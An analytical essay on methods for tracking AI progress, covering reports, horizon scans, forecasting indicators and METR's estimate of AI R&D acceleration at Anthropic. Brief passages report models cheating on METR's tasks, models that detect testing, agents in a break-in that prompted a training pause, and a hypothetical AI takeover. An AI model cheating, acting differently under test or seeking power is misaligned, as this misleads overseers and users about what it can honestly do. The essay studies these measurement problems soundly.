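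The first edition appeared in January 2025. On 15 October that year the committee published a "Key Update", a shorter report on a few important developments. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving much too fast for one report a year. Significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks, according to the update's abstract on the website of the Quebec research institute Mila.

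If developments occur evenly through the year, an annual report covers them an average of six months late, even if drafting takes no time. A quarterly report would cut the average delay to six weeks.

The updates came irregularly. Readers waited about nine months for the first and 41 days for the second, which the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced on 25 November (*Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second full edition followed in February 2026. A development from early spring 2025 could therefore have waited half a year for its first mention, while one from late October might have appeared within weeks.

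The updates also covered fewer subjects. The first dealt with capabilities and the risks they create. The second, which Bengio (2025) wrote with 68 co-authors, dealt with technical safeguards and risk management. A committee that shortens its report to publish sooner must choose its subjects more strictly and leave any that fit neither update for the full edition.

The 2026 edition again covered a wider range of topics. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), its findings included underground markets for ready-made AI hacking tools and models that can tell when they are being tested. The full edition is therefore the main chance to correct an update's omissions, although Bengio chairs both. The broad membership should also help, since specialists are likely to notice when a report leaves out their field, but it helps less with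 developments that belong to no established field.

### Inclusion rules

Epoch AI's list of notable models depends less on debate because its staff apply stated criteria of technical advance, historical significance and citations. Anyone can use these criteria to question a decision, which is hard to do with a newsroom's judgement.

Citations take time to accumulate, and historical significance is often clear only years later, so a recent model has to qualify mainly on its performance. This favours models with high test scores over those that introduce an idea whose value nobody has yet recognised. The citation criterion also favours researchers who publish their methods over companies that release a model without a detailed paper.

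Lists of models also miss progress that comes without a new model. Testers raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing only the software around it, which was a large gain in what the system could do. Such lists will also contain little information about a system that a company uses only internally, since outsiders may not know it exists.

Epoch's staff check for omissions themselves and correct them by adding models later, so the most recent years are the least complete. An analyst who sees fewer notable models in the latest year than in the one before should recheck the figure later before concluding that progress has slowed.

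### Structured scans and software

Horizon scanning is the search for developments that nobody is tracking yet. Organizers usually collect many suggestions and have experts narrow them down in stages. Many scans use the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements anonymously, see how the others answered and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and revising lets experts respond to arguments they had not considered.

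The World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026) combined this method with software. In earlier years the Forum had surveyed experts for nominations. For 2026 it used language models instead, in a system built by the scientific publisher Frontiers. The selection had five stages:

1. Three language models nominated technologies in eight academic fields and 13 industries, using data on scientific articles and industry news. They produced more than 1,200 nominations.
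2. The organisers cut these to about 80, partly by measuring how often scientific articles had mentioned the related concepts over ten years. They also asked the Forum's own specialists and removed technologies from earlier lists.
3. Over two months, outside researchers examined the candidates closest to their own fields and reduced the 80 to 20.
4. The organisers gave each of the 20 a score for its potential to solve large social problems and another for business activity.
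5. In February 2026 an advisory council assessed the 20 anonymously, discussed them in two meetings and voted. Members could also propose "wildcards" from outside the list.

The first cut removed about 93% of the nominations, so most of the selection happened before any outside expert saw the list. The council had two 90-minute meetings, which would allow nine minutes for each of 20 technologies if it divided the time equally and spent none on wildcards.

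Three models could each nominate up to ten technologies for each of 21 fields or industries, which makes at most 630 nominations. To reach 1,200, the organisers must have run the system more than once or taken nominations from elsewhere, but they do not explain which in their published method.

Software has clear advantages at the first stage because it can cover 21 subjects in the same format and does not favour the research of whoever happens to answer a survey. The organisers used three models to check one another's answers. But two of them, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5, came from OpenAI, and all language models learn from much the same public text. If that text contains little about a technology, all three may miss it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

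The later filters favour technologies that are already established. The instructions to the models ruled out theoretical proposals. A new idea can do well on the article measure if papers about it multiply quickly, but one with hardly any papers leaves little to measure. The business score gave 45% of its weight to funding, 30% to the number of active companies and 25% to recent growth. The organisers used logarithms to limit the effect of the largest sums, so a rise from $10 million to $100 million counts as much as one from $100 million to $1 billion. A technology with no investors still scores badly on this measure. These choices suit a list aimed at business and government, but they put the weak signals that horizon scanning is supposed to find at a disadvantage.

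The outside researchers confirmed that technologies were new and important, and recommended which ones to drop. The wildcards let the council add technologies the models had missed. A better check would be to run the old expert survey alongside the software for a year and compare the nominations. Any technology that many experts named but no model picked would show a gap in the software's coverage.

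The scan is also slow by the standards of AI. The Forum published its list on 23 June, about four months after the council met. At the recent rate of turnover, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index could easily have changed twice in that time. This delay matters little for a technology that takes a decade to mature, but it makes such a list a poor guide to what AI systems can do now.

Many forecasting systems based on language models search for recent news each time they receive a question. Typically, the model turns the question into search queries, rates the resulting articles for relevance, and bases its forecast on the few it rates highest. Suppose the question is whether a company will release a new model by March. Queries with the company's name will find its announcements and rumours about the date, but they may miss a report that a supplier's factory has closed, which could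 delay the release.

Developers can test the search step by removing it and asking the system the same questions again. If accuracy falls, the articles were useful. The test has to exclude articles published after the forecast date, which might give away the answer. Even a fair test shows only that the chosen articles were better than none. It can't detect articles the search missed, such as the one on the factory. To find those, somebody has to search separately, with different queries or by hand, and see whether the extra articles change the forecast.

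## Choosing in advance what to watch

Editors, committees and search software mostly choose among things that have already happened. Analysts can also write down beforehand which observations would favour one forecast over another. Forecasters call these observations indicators. Analysts who have said publicly what a result would mean will find it harder to explain the result away later.

### The dispute over a fire alarm

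In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no event short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that AGI is near. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

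Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they watch others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but no shared signal that lets people react without looking foolish.

One reason to choose in advance is that the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some people once thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to win the world chess championship, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's methods for playing Go were more general. He admitted that others could just as well conclude that Go had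 been easier than it looked, and there is no record of other civilisations to show how long AGI takes to arrive after such a victory.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts will see AGI coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. At a conference where a panel had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panellists for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that AI would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50% and 60%. A few months later a new method reached about 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

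MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for agreement before acting will, at best, act too late to help much. MIRI is the research institute that published the essay.

Katja Grace (2021), who surveys AI researchers about their forecasts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that groups seldom need an alarm. She accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, but she thinks this slows their response without stopping it. Evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Even real fire alarms often fail. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment an alarm was ringing too, and people who sat with actors still stayed in the room. (She also collected tweets about ignored alarms, which are weaker evidence, since hardly anyone tweets about an alarm that worked.)

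Later events fit Grace's account somewhat better. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Opinion can evidently change a lot without an alarm. But Yudkowsky had allowed for shortening timelines, and he expected people to keep disagreeing anyway, as they have.

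Both writers are concerned with what a whole society will accept, but an analyst can act on a chosen indicator without anyone else's agreement. Yudkowsky's question to the panel is a good way to find an indicator.

### Newman's two scenarios

In January 2025 Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a list of indicators for judging whether AGI was close. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. He then described the slowest and the fastest progress he could seriously argue for, and looked for differences between them that the public could see.

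In the slow scenario, AI keeps improving at self-contained problems with clear right answers but not at much else. It makes AI researchers at most twice as fast. By 2035 it is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world still works much as it did before. In the fast scenario, machine-generated training data replaces scarce human text, AI takes over most of the work of running experiments, and several breakthroughs give it abilities such as learning on the job. Even in this scenario, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

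He thought the most important difference was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he wasn't sure that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see it. His public indicators were therefore less direct. If the fast scenario was right, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Five can be compared with evidence from 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence | Result |
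|---|---|---|
| Superhuman scores on very hard problems | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI | Met |
| Agents that stay on course for hours, with months in prospect | METR's 50% time horizon rose from nearly five hours in December 2025 to about 12 hours in 2026 | Partly met |
| Growing investment in data centres | Sarma and colleagues reported continued growth in early 2026 | Met at that date |
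| Adoption beyond enthusiasts, with gains across the economy | Sarma and colleagues found no effect yet in aggregate statistics | Not met at that date |
| One breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | No agreed way to count breakthroughs | Unclear |

A record on FrontierMath has a fairly modest likelihood ratio, even though the mathematics result looks like the clearest success for the fast scenario because 97.6% leaves even an elite specialist almost no room to do better. Newman's slow scenario also included ever more impressive results on FrontierMath, but it expected the gains to stay within mathematics, programming and similar fields. Equal progress on tasks with no clear answer, such as planning a marketing campaign from a company's internal documents, would therefore be better evidence for the fast scenario.

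METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. Newman wanted agents that could work in open environments, handle tasks without clear right or wrong answers, and resist people who try to trick them. METR's easily checked software tasks are a poor test of those abilities.

Slow adoption is weaker evidence against the fast scenario than the table suggests. Newman wrote that regulation and entrenched interests might hold back the wider economy but not AI development, in which case AGI could still be close. That is reasonable, but it means that fast adoption would support the fast scenario while slow adoption would hardly count against it.

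The list leans towards fast progress, though less than a count of the results would suggest. It also depends on Newman's view that AGI needs several more breakthroughs, and two readers who commented would have drawn up different lists. One asked whether Newman would change his mind if AI made research staff ten times as productive, which the reader thought could happen just by scaling up existing methods. The other replied that computing power limits AI research far more than staff time does.

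### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) starts from how some capabilities depend on others, rather than comparing two stories about the future as Newman did. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners used to detect bad air.

People had proposed canaries for AI before, but they had picked them by judgement. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises one such article, whose candidates included AI that formulates its own learning problems, AI that can truly replace doctors, and conversation systems that can answer complex questions. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a procedure, and *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) presented a first version of it. It has three steps:

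1. Experts name the milestones on the way to some event, such as the automation of many kinds of job.
2. They draw a map together that shows which milestones depend on which others.
3. They choose as canaries the milestones on which many others depend.

Suppose the event is an AI system that can run a small shop alone. The experts name five milestones: bookkeeping, negotiating with suppliers, handling complaints, planning stock, and remembering events over several months. They decide that negotiation, complaints and planning all require long-term memory, which makes it the canary. They also decide that no other milestone depends on bookkeeping, so flawless bookkeeping would not bring the others closer, even if it got more press coverage.

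The method assumes that some advances unlock many others. Cremer and Whittlestone's example from AI is stochastic gradient descent, a way of training neural networks by many small corrections, which arguably enabled rapid progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. They describe the method as a prototype and applied it to language models that could undermine democracy and to progress towards human-level AI. They point out that a survey can show that experts disagree about dates, but not why or what would change their minds. They also want early warnings so that the public has time to debate a technology before it is in use.

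A canary is most informative before it appears. If running the shop requires long-term memory, a system without it cannot be close to running one. Once systems have long-term memory, other obstacles may delay the shop for years, or the wait could be very short if developers can add memory to systems that already have everything else. A dependency map contains no dates, so the experts would have to estimate this interval separately.

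The map of dependencies may also be wrong. Experts who believed that championship chess required general reasoning would have included that dependency, and would then have mistaken Deep Blue's victory for evidence of general reasoning. Yudkowsky's selection effect makes such errors likely among the first milestones that machines reach. Analysts can reduce the risk by asking, for each dependency, whether a machine might reach the milestone without the supposed prerequisite.

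### Conditional trees

Counting dependencies doesn't show how much a forecast should change. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure this for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined that outcome as the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it substantially and that they thought were at least 10% likely, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened. The answers form a tree in which each branch leads to a new probability. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each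 event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not happen.

From these answers, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which here means how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief, not what it is worth to a decision maker. A simple version multiplies the size of each possible change by its probability. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 4% and considers three events (all the numbers are invented):

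| Event by 2030 | Probability | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI accident kills thousands | 10% | 13% | 3% | 1.8 points |
| A new model sets a benchmark record | 90% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 0.18 points |
| An AI system takes over a government | 0.1% | 50% | 3.95% | 0.09 points |

For the accident, the calculation is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. A takeover would change the forecast much more than an accident would, but the forecaster is almost certain that a takeover won't happen, so watching for one is worth about a twentieth as much as watching for an accident.

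McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, so answering it would still leave most of the uncertainty in place. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

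The comparison was somewhat unfair to the platforms, which choose questions because people find them interesting rather than to inform a forecast about extinction. It shows that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter for that forecast. It is unknown whether platform staff would have done as well as the interviewers if given the same task.

All the scores also depend on eight people's predictions of what they would think in the future. They were working quickly on unusually difficult questions and may react differently when the events happen. Nobody can check until the questions start to resolve in 2030. In August 2024 the institute opened the extinction question to the public with four of its most informative indicators. On *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on the forecasting platform Metaculus, anyone can also estimate the risk of extinction assuming a given indicator has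 or has not come true.

How useful a question is depends on the views of the person asking it. The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical of extinction, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, who were very worried, also highly valued questions about advanced capabilities and alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes another project by the institute, reports a similar division. The sceptics in that project were not persuaded by theoretical arguments but said they would change their minds if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. A list of questions written by only one camp may therefore contain little that would change the other's mind.

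The method is expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each, perhaps with language models to help write and filter them.

### Triggers for reassessment

Organisations can also use indicators to decide when to reopen a decision. Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for governments whose plans assume that AGI is decades away. These governments would need to revise their assumptions if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

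The software trigger is fairly close to what METR already measures. Two working weeks are 80 hours, so a time horizon of 12 hours would have to double just under three times, which would take about eleven months at four months per doubling. But the trigger doesn't include a success rate, so one system that finishes one such project might satisfy it years before systems can finish such projects reliably.

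The research trigger is harder to apply, because whether it has been met depends on what one counts. At one company, AI might write 90% of the code, do 60% of the hours of work that people used to do, and choose 5% of the experiments. That company would be past 50% on the first two measures but far below it on the third. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share their figures, partly for fear of regulation. They recommend that companies agree now on a standard way to measure automation.

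If either trigger were met, Sarma and colleagues would reassess the plan rather than set off a policy automatically. Their response would then depend on the kind of policy. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. Help for workers can wait until the effects on jobs and wages are measurable, except that retraining programmes take governments years to set up and so must be started earlier.

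### How indicators fail

When people care about an indicator, they start to optimise for it, and it loses its value as a measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. FrontierMath, which is on Newman's list, was exposed to this from the start. OpenAI had paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them did not learn this until the company announced a high score. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the result.

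Secret or frequently replaced test questions make it harder to train a model to the test. Analysts can also choose outcomes that are valuable in themselves. If a company trains a model specifically to complete month-long projects for customers and the model succeeds, the customers still benefit. Companies can also have a reason to understate progress, such as reporting that AI does 45% of their research when they expect new rules at 50%.

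Even an indicator chosen in good faith can pass its threshold without anyone agreeing that it has. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional examinations and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Loose wording makes agreement harder. For example, the computer program Racter had a book published in 1984, which would satisfy "an AI writes a published book", but people were interested in the book mainly because a computer had written it.

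The Forecasting Research Institute's questions are much more precise, but some still leave room for argument. One is whether, by 2050, a costly AI system will seek power, for example by hacking, and developers will have to try to disable it. One analyst might say that OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in was a response to power-seeking. Another might say that the agents were only trying to do well on a test, and that pausing training doesn't disable anything. Analysts can settle some of these arguments beforehand by naming a judge and writing down borderline cases. They can also record how much each possible answer would change their own forecasts.

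Even a precise list of indicators misses developments that nobody thought to include. Newman tried to allow for this by including unexpected breakthroughs among his indicators, but analysts can't look for something without knowing what it is, and they can easily argue afterwards about whether it counted. His scenarios also left out deliberate pauses, so an analyst who relied on the list could have mistaken OpenAI's delays in 2026 for a sign of slow progress.

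Interviewing more people from more fields will produce a wider range of developments to watch, but still only ones that somebody has imagined. Analysts can guard against this by also recording important developments that matched nothing on the list. If these accumulate faster than the developments that did match, the analysts should draw up a new list.

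## How analysts weigh benchmarks, company data and field results

Steve Newman doubted that outsiders could observe his preferred indicator, how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2026 an outside group, METR, had a chance to try when its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

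METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's list of what its staff saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, headcount, counts of code and surveys of staff. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Its staff therefore examined Anthropic's test results without repeating the tests.

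### Scores on Anthropic's index

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A LessWrong contributor redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and gave the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

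METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the estimate doesn't depend on when the company released the models. Three of them finished training between July and October and were still internal, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including these three raised the estimate. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

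thezvi concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. A single jump of ten points raises every later forecast by ten points, whereas a speedup from 15 to 29 points a year raises the forecast by 14 points after one year and 28 after two. The internal models are evidence against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper trend fits the data quite well.

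| Models and method | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the newest internal ones | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including the newest internal ones | 1.9 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 after the jump |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The last row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval. Such an interval usually accounts for the scatter of scores around the trend lines, but not for uncertainty about which models to include or where the old trend ends. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied its choices, the lowest estimate was 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration.

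METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the leaders. If a more typical earlier pace were 20 points a year, the same recent progress would give a ratio of only 1.45.

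OpenAI's data raise a similar problem. In November 2026 the company published its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. The figures had improved sharply since early in the year. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The measure also leaves out whatever a company does after pre-training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

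### How benchmarks lose their value

AECI has the faults of the benchmarks behind it, and these can push an estimate of acceleration in either direction.

Once a test is saturated, it can no longer show further progress. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, which was the right response. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that replacing a saturated test with a harder one leaves no long-term trend to extend, because scores on the two tests can't be compared. METR designed the time horizon to get around this problem.

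Contamination occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers in training, which raises its score without raising its ability. Analysts estimate acceleration by comparing two rates of progress, so contamination distorts the estimate only if the amount has changed. Adding five points to every model's score would not change the slope of the trend, but adding nothing in 2024 and ten points in 2026 would make progress look faster than it was.

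Changes to the harness, the software around a model, work the same way. Different harnesses moved GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points, so a company that keeps improving its harness will see scores rise faster than its models improve. A customer who will use the same harness should count the extra gain, but an analyst who wants to know how quickly the models are improving should hold the harness fixed.

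An index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR gives this as a reason its estimate may be too high for AI research as a whole. METR also saw evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so analysts can't simply lower the figure.

Time horizons become unreliable when a model can do most of the tasks in the set. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finds the length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80% time horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The upper limit of the 50% estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR put down to noise from limited test data.

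Because the curve is so shallow, a few results on long tasks can change the estimate greatly. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours, and a model with a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.5 attempts twenty of them. If it completes 11, its 50% time horizon is about 23 hours. If it completes 15, the estimate rises to 105 hours, and with 17 it reaches 311 hours. All three estimates extend the curve beyond the longest tasks tested.

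METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things. An employer who needs honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know the limits of the model's ability may prefer to leave those attempts out, since the model might have been able to do the tasks without cheating. A forecaster who extends a trend line from one of these figures should also try the others.

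Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend. METR's 2026 revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold under the old estimate. Some of that difference may be real, because METR had already suspected faster growth in 2024, though based on only six models.

### What caused the acceleration

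Even a perfect index would not show why Anthropic's progress sped up. The company could have used more computing power, hired better researchers or had several good ideas in one year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its staff had internal figures to check this against. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both may be right, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. The economists' analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

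METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. This estimate deserves much less weight than the 1.9 figure, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress, not its share of all progress. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate, and without it the company would still be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. The amount AI adds depends heavily on the total acceleration. If the company were progressing at 1.3 times the old rate, AI would be adding only 0.24 times that rate, and at 3 times the old rate it would be adding 1.6 times.

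### What staff report about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, METR's reasons included that people answered with little effort and that a gain for each employee is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

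The second reason can explain most of the difference between twelve and two. Suppose staff work takes up 55% of the time in a research project, and waiting for training runs and experiments takes up the other 45%. If AI speeds up the staff work twelvefold, the project goes about twice as fast. A sixfold speedup would already make it go 1.8 times as fast. So the polls could be accurate and still be consistent with METR's estimate, but for the same reason they are weak evidence of the company's pace.

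The polls are probably inaccurate, however. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR decided at random which tasks allowed AI, so the slowdown can't be explained by developers saving AI for the harder ones.

This error is too small to explain the Slack polls by itself. The developers thought their tasks had taken 80% of the usual time when they had taken 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing twelve by 1.5 still leaves eight. But the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them, and nobody knows how large the error is with today's much stronger tools.

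METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call its results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the experiment will probably underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. The earlier 2025 trial is therefore still a good reason to discount self-reports, but it is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now.

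Surveys can be better than a quick poll. METR (2026) calls them "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Its own survey covered 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. It had separate questions about how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced. Gains in speed and value can differ a lot. A programmer who uses AI to build ten tools in a day, when colleagues need only one of them, has gained more in speed than in value.

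In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation. An analyst who checked only whether METR endorsed the conclusion would have given the survey far too much credit.

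LessWrong contributor wunan quotes an earlier set of Anthropic self-reports in which the median productivity gain was twofold and the mean more than threefold, so a few very high answers probably raised the mean. Vague wording may also raise it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for a reported fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be just as happy to give up all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

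Counting output avoids the problems of memory and wording but can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic concedes that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly does so, because the figure measures quantity and not quality.

### Evidence that only METR saw

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose the fact of any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

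Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it doesn't make the hidden evidence more convincing to people who can't read it.

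thezvi infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers should not assume that the missing pages would settle the matter.

Analysts can instead treat METR's conclusion as expert testimony. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Its staff had also thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns. People who change their minds are usually more persuasive than those who find what they expected. But METR's staff relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. The staff also disagreed among themselves.

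METR's staff saw no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they got more detailed information, and they are not confident in it. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which shortages METR considered most likely.

Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much private access can add. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the figure had been 1.2.

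*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes how many forecasters moved their timelines earlier after METR's report. Those who had already accounted for the 1.7 figure in the Haiku document had only two new pieces of evidence: a slightly higher figure from overlapping data and the judgement of people who had seen more.

### Task lengths in real work

In November 2026 Naam argued that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do on its own. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how often their models succeed at tasks their staff give them. He found that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

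He compares these figures with time horizons he estimates from capability index scores, using the rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The estimates are about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long, and about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long. Such conversions can produce estimates far beyond the measurements. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used one to go from a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to an estimate of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6.

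Some gap was to be expected, because an expert in a particular field might do a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmer on whom METR bases its task lengths. Allowing for a tenfold difference would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Naam considers this and still regards the discrepancies as very large.

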